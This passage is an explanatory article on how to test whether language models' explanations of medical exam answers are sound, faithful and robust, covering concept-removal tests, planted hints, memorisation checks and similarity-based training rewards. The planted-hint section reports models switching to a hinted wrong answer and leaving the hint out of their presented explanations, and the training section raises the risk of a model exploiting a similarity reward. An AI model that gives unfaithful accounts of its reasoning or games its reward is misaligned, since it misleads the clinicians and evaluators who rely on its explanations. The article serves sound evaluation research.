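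Suppose a commentary states that patients under 35 with an invented illness, "Tarn's disease", need a blue scan and older patients need a red one. A careful reader would find the right sentence for a 30-year-old patient without knowing anything about the disease. The reader would also get full marks if the doctor's reason were false, since the scoring program only compares words.

Real models are also better at using a written explanation than at reasoning without one. In the masking experiment by Alonso and colleagues, the full commentary raised Mistral's accuracy by 26 points. So for about a quarter of the questions, the model could use an explanation but couldn't find the answer without one.

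Reading is still a useful skill to test. Some medical tools have to answer from a document, such as a hospital guideline, and show the user the passage that supports the answer. Span selection is a fair test of that. It could also help a team choose a model judge, because a judge that can't find the doctor's reason in a commentary can't compare anything with it. A model that does well could also suggest spans to the annotators of a new exam, who would then only have to correct them.

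### Writing an explanation that experts would accept

If a model's reason matches the one a doctor wrote, other doctors would probably accept it too. A mismatch is much weaker evidence of a mistake. In the Spanish study, only about a fifth of the reasons that the judge considered sound matched the commentary. A score that rewarded only matches would mostly measure how often a model gives the same reason as one volunteer doctor.

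Adding references helps less than one might expect. Suppose each doctor has a 20% chance of mentioning any given sound reason, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them mentions it is then

1 − 0.8^(number of doctors)

which is 36% with two doctors, 67% with five and 89% with ten. Real doctors probably overlap more than this, because they tend to mention the most obvious reason, so the true figures would be lower.

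A "valid" label solves the coverage problem, but it makes the score depend on the judge's own medical knowledge. It is best to report the share of accepted reasons both with and without this label. In the Spanish study, the share was 79 to 89% with the label and 14 to 18% without it, depending on the model. Doctors would probably accept a share much closer to the higher figures, but confirming that requires doctors to rate a sample of the "valid" reasons.

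### Whether the explanation led to the answer

A model that applied the rule about age and one that memorised the answer could explain the choice of ultrasound in identical words. Any score based on the text alone must be the same for both, however good the reference is and whoever does the grading. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of grading methods, makes the same point and recommends testing faithfulness in a separate experiment.

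In the lump example, a researcher could change the woman's age to 60. If the model based its answer on her age, it should no longer choose ultrasound as the only first step. If the researcher instead deletes the mention of the grandmother's cancer, the answer should stay the same. This kind of experiment needs neither a reference explanation nor a correct answer, because it tests whether the model's answer changes in the way its explanation implies.

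#### Removing the findings a model cites

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran such experiments on 150 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam. Each of six models gave an answer, its reasoning and the main clinical concepts behind the answer, such as a symptom or a diagnosis. To test stability, the researchers asked every question ten times. To test causal effect, they removed the cited concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. They also had GPT-4o-mini reword each question in three ways without changing the medical content.

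| Model | Same answer across ten runs | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 83% | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 92% | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91% | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 96% | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 73% | 28% | 51% |

Removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. The rate was 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then add a plausible explanation.

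These scores don't establish whether the concepts a model cites affected its answer. Exam cases usually contain several findings that point to the same diagnosis. A model could use all of them and still give the same answer when one is removed, so the test can miss concepts that mattered. It can also count concepts that didn't matter, because some answers change for no medical reason. Rewording the question changed the answer 22.5% of the time on average, almost as often as removing a concept. For GLM, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, rewording had at least as much effect as removal, so the test gives no evidence that the concepts these models cited mattered more than the phrasing. For DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, removal had a clearly larger effect than rewording.

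This comparison is rough because rewording changes the whole text, while removing a finding changes only a few words. A better control would be to remove a finding that the model *didn't* cite. Without that control, the difference between right and wrong answers could simply be because a model tends to be less confident in its wrong answers, so any edit can change them.

Each model's explanations sounded similar across repeated runs, with average similarity scores between 0.66 and 0.89 out of 1, but its lists of key concepts overlapped by only 3 to 13%. Some of the low overlap may come from wording, if "cardiac anomalies" and "heart defect" counted as different concepts. Pairs of different models agreed on the answer 81% of the time but shared only 9% of their cited concepts, so a second model giving the same answer doesn't confirm the first one's reasoning.

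Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, did a similar removal test with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. The models had to quote the part of the question behind each step of their reasoning, and the researchers blanked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. The researchers treat this as a lower bound, because removing one step at a time can't reveal steps that work together. They also report that removals helped more often than they harmed, which is misleading because it compares shares of two groups of different sizes. The share of wrong answers that became right was larger than the share of right answers that became wrong, but the models had few wrong answers, so accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points.

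#### Planting a hint

Researchers can also try to influence a model's answer and check whether its explanation mentions the influence. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question saying that a certain wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74 to 85% of the time, although they had answered 86 to 92% of the questions correctly without the hint. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude mentioned it about half the time.

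Hint tests give stronger evidence of unfaithful explanations than the removal tests do, because the researchers know what changed the answer. If a model switches to a wrong diagnosis because of a hint and then cites only symptoms to justify it, its explanation leaves out the main cause of the switch.

Models that write out long reasoning before answering do better, but not reliably. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave twelve open reasoning models 498 questions from general knowledge and science tests, with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of cases. Young cites earlier work that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the figures depend on the method of counting.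 The strongest models of late 2026 could behave differently.

The most important result for exam explanations is that a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers they presented. A benchmark that grades only the final explanation therefore grades the less complete account. Young describes the models as suppressing the acknowledgement, but the figures show only that it is missing, and short answers leave out many things.

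#### When written reasoning does matter

A model's written reasoning can still affect its answers. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) describes an experiment on two medical models that accept images. Editing a detail in the models' stated reasoning changed 32.5% of one model's previously correct answers and 46.0% of the other's. The effect was larger when the model had to continue from the altered reasoning than when the altered claim appeared in a new prompt, by 39.8 points for one model but only 4.9 for the other.

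*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier research finding that a model's stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. At other times, the model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. Explanations are therefore less likely to be faithful on exam questions that a model can answer without writing anything. The four models in the Spanish study even answered more questions correctly when they gave only a number. The order of the output also matters, because an explanation written after the model states its choice can't have produced that choice.

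#### Using an explanation to predict answers

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation by whether it helps predict what a model will do when the input changes. In one example, Gemma-3-27B described what a short piece of code does and got the range of its output wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. Two of the code's inputs were named "max" and "min". When they were named "a" and "b" instead, the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names were evidently misleading it.

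An investigation like this costs about $1 to $2, so it is affordable for a whole exam test set. There doesn't seem to be an easy substitute for the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's internal activity, but none helped it predict the effect of an edit better than it could from the conversation alone.

Researchers warn against relying only on planted hints. They cite a method for making explanations more faithful that gained 35 points in tests with hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. For medical exams, it would be better to edit the details that doctors and models cite, such as the patient's age.

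### Whether the model will reason as well on new cases

#### Memorised questions and explanations

Because the MIR commentary is public, a model may have memorised the reasons as well as the answers. If it repeats the doctor's sentence about patients under 35 from memory, the judge will label its reason "same" and the model will get full credit for reasoning it didn't do.

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation by comparing exams held before and after the models' release. All four models came out before January 2026, when candidates sat the "2025" exam.

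| Model | Accuracy on the 2018–2024 exams | Accuracy on the 2025 exam | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 75.6% | 76.8% | +1.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 72.9% | 77.8% | +4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.2% | 78.9% | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.6% | 65.5% | +3.9 |

All four models scored slightly higher on the new exam. This is reassuring, because heavy reliance on memory should have lowered their scores. But the new exam has only 194 scored questions, which gives a margin of error of about six points, and it may have been easier. Human candidates' scores would help show whether it was, but the researchers found none for 2025.

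The comparison also covers only which options the models chose, not their reasons, so it can't show whether the models had memorised explanations. A team could use the exam of 23 January 2027 to find out, by saving the answers and reasons of models released before that date and grading them once doctors publish their commentary.

#### From exams to real cases

An exam question contains the relevant findings and a short list of possible answers. Real cases rarely do, so a model that reasons well on exams may do worse in practice. To study this in law, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALSCOPE*, tested 28 models on 861 questions from legal exams in four countries and on 276 tasks based on real Chinese judgments. For each case task, the model had to argue for or against the court's view on one issue, using only the facts provided and choosing the relevant laws itself.

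Models that did well on the exams generally did well on the cases, with a correlation of 0.817. The correlation falls to about 0.72 without LLaMA 3.1 8B, a very weak model that came last on both. Exam scores were also a poor predictor of how good models differed on the cases. Six models scored above 80 out of 100 on the exams, and their case scores ranged from 73 to 93.

The case scores are also less certain. On exam answers, where the automatic grader had a reference answer, its scores had a correlation of 0.910 with human reviewers' scores. On the cases, the correlation with lawyers' scores was only 0.312. The grader, GPT-5.5, gave its highest case score to GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, which the lawyers ranked ninth. The lawyers marked only ten tasks per model, so their ranking is also rough. Still, a team that moves from exam questions to real cases can't assume its grader will remain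 as accurate.

#### Getting it right every time

A model can also reason well on a case once and badly the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 groups of four closely related versions. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four versions correctly on four tries each, their average fell to 85.8%.

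If errors occurred at random, the drop would have been much larger. A model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only

0.97^16 ≈ 0.61

or 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. However, the versions next to those questions were often no problem. For the twelve best models, 61 to 85% of the groups with any error had errors on only one of the four versions. A model that handles three versions of a case may therefore still fail on the fourth.

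Requiring consistency also reveals differences between models that don't show up on single tries. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right.

These figures don't carry over to medical exams, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had already caused at least one model to fail, and about three quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. But an exam benchmark could use the same design, with several versions of each case and several tries. Some versions should have a different correct answer, because in about 8% of the wrong answers the models had solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the altered detail. A model that has memorised an MIR question could make the same mistake when the patient's age changes.

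### When the score becomes a training target

A developer can use similarity to expert explanations to train a model as well as test it. In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, using questions from Italian medical school entrance exams that tutors had written explanations for. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores several of the model's outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

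A small encoder turned each explanation into a vector, and the program compared the vectors:

reward = 4 × (similarity to the tutor's explanation − similarity to an average explanation)

The program had to subtract the second similarity because all exam explanations resemble each other somewhat. Similarities of 0.85 and 0.65, for example, gave a reward of 0.8. The model could also earn up to one point each for the correct answer, the required format and some written reasoning before the answer. The program added these points together, so an explanation that sounded like the tutor's earned its reward even when the answer was wrong.

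Three model judges then compared explanations from differently trained versions on logic, maths and physics questions. The results are Elo ratings, where a higher number means more wins.

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reward for vector similarity | 1554 |
| Reward for word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 1507 |
| Reward from a model judge | 1481 |
| None (the starting model) | 1467 |

Under the usual Elo formula, a 47-point lead means winning about 57% of comparisons. Accuracy rose from 46.5% for the starting model to 58.1% with vector similarity as the reward and 58.0% with each of the other two rewards. The judges preferred the explanations from the model trained on vector similarity, although its answers were only about as accurate as those of the other two trained models.

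Pappone and colleagues describe this as an improvement in "faithfulness", but a judge's preference can only show that an explanation is plausible. Nothing in the reward connects the explanation to the way the model reached its answer. The researchers acknowledge that a model could exploit the reward in unexpected ways but didn't test for this. An obvious risk is that adding "not" to a sentence may barely change its vector.

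After a model has been trained on the similarity score, a high score is much weaker evidence of good reasoning, because the model has learned to produce text that scores well and the tutors' style is easier to imitate than their judgement. A developer should therefore test the model with a method that wasn't used in training, such as doctors' blind ratings or edited cases. The same problem can affect developers who never meant to train on the score, because HiTZ publishes most of the CasiMedicos questions as training data.

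Training on explanations doesn't always improve a model's answers. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained an older model, LLaMA-2-7B, on 18 tasks with and without explanations written by GPT-3.5. The explanations greatly improved its maths but lowered its accuracy on 11 of the tasks.

### Checks that need no reference

Most medical questions have no published commentary. A method that doesn't need commentary could test a model on new, unpublished cases, where memorisation isn't a problem. It also wouldn't favour one doctor's way of explaining an answer. Tests that repeat, reword or edit a question already work without commentary, but they don't show whether an explanation is medically sound.

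*Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to assess soundness without a reference. Its benchmark, *UroReason*, has 40 real cases from children's urology. A small model recommended the next step for each patient and explained why, and two physicians labelled the 305 statements in its explanations. The published rates imply that 160 statements were sound and 145 were wrong, only partly true or too vague.

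Model judges that read the statements without a reference accepted most of the faulty ones. Qwen3-30B flagged only 6 of the 145, and the best judge, GPT-5.4-mini, flagged 63.

The researchers' alternative uses a language model to check whether the case description and earlier statements support each new statement. A program then traces that support backwards and passes a statement only if everything it depends on leads back to the case. With GPT-OSS-120B as the language model, this method flagged 93 of the 145 faulty statements, but also 76 of the 160 sound ones.

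The method did not do much better than chance. It scored between 0.549 and 0.577, depending on the language model, on the researchers' combined measure, where a coin toss would score 0.5. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.568 as a direct judge. If a doctor read only the statements that the best version flagged, 55% of them would be faulty, compared with 48% in a random sample. The method is therefore too weak even to decide which statements a doctor should read first.

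One likely reason for the false alarms is that medical explanations depend on knowledge that isn't in the case. "Doctors start with ultrasound in patients under 35" is true, but nothing in the description of the woman with the lump supports it. The method also doesn't check facts, so a false statement can pass, and so can everything that follows from it. A doctor's commentary provides the outside knowledge this kind of check lacks. Where good commentary exists, it makes sense to check an explanation's content against it, and to use edited and repeated questions to check what the commentary can't show.

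### The evidence each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence needed | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can recognise an expert's explanation | A span-selection score well above the score for returning the whole commentary, on text without giveaway cues | The score stays the same when the team removes the question |
| The model can write an explanation that experts would accept | Reference-based judging that allows for other sound reasons, plus doctors' blind ratings of a sample | Doctors reject many of the reasons that the judge labelled "valid" |
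| The model's answer came from its explanation | Experiments that change the findings the model cites, with changes to other findings as a control | Changing a cited finding affects the answer no more often than changing one the model didn't cite |
| The model will reason as well on new cases | Sound reasons on questions written after its release, on several versions of each case and on repeated tries, plus expert-marked real cases | The share of sound reasons falls on a new exam of similar difficulty, or when a detail of an old question changes |
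| Training on expert explanations improved the model's reasoning | Better results on new questions, using a measure that played no part in training | Only the similarity to expert explanations improves |
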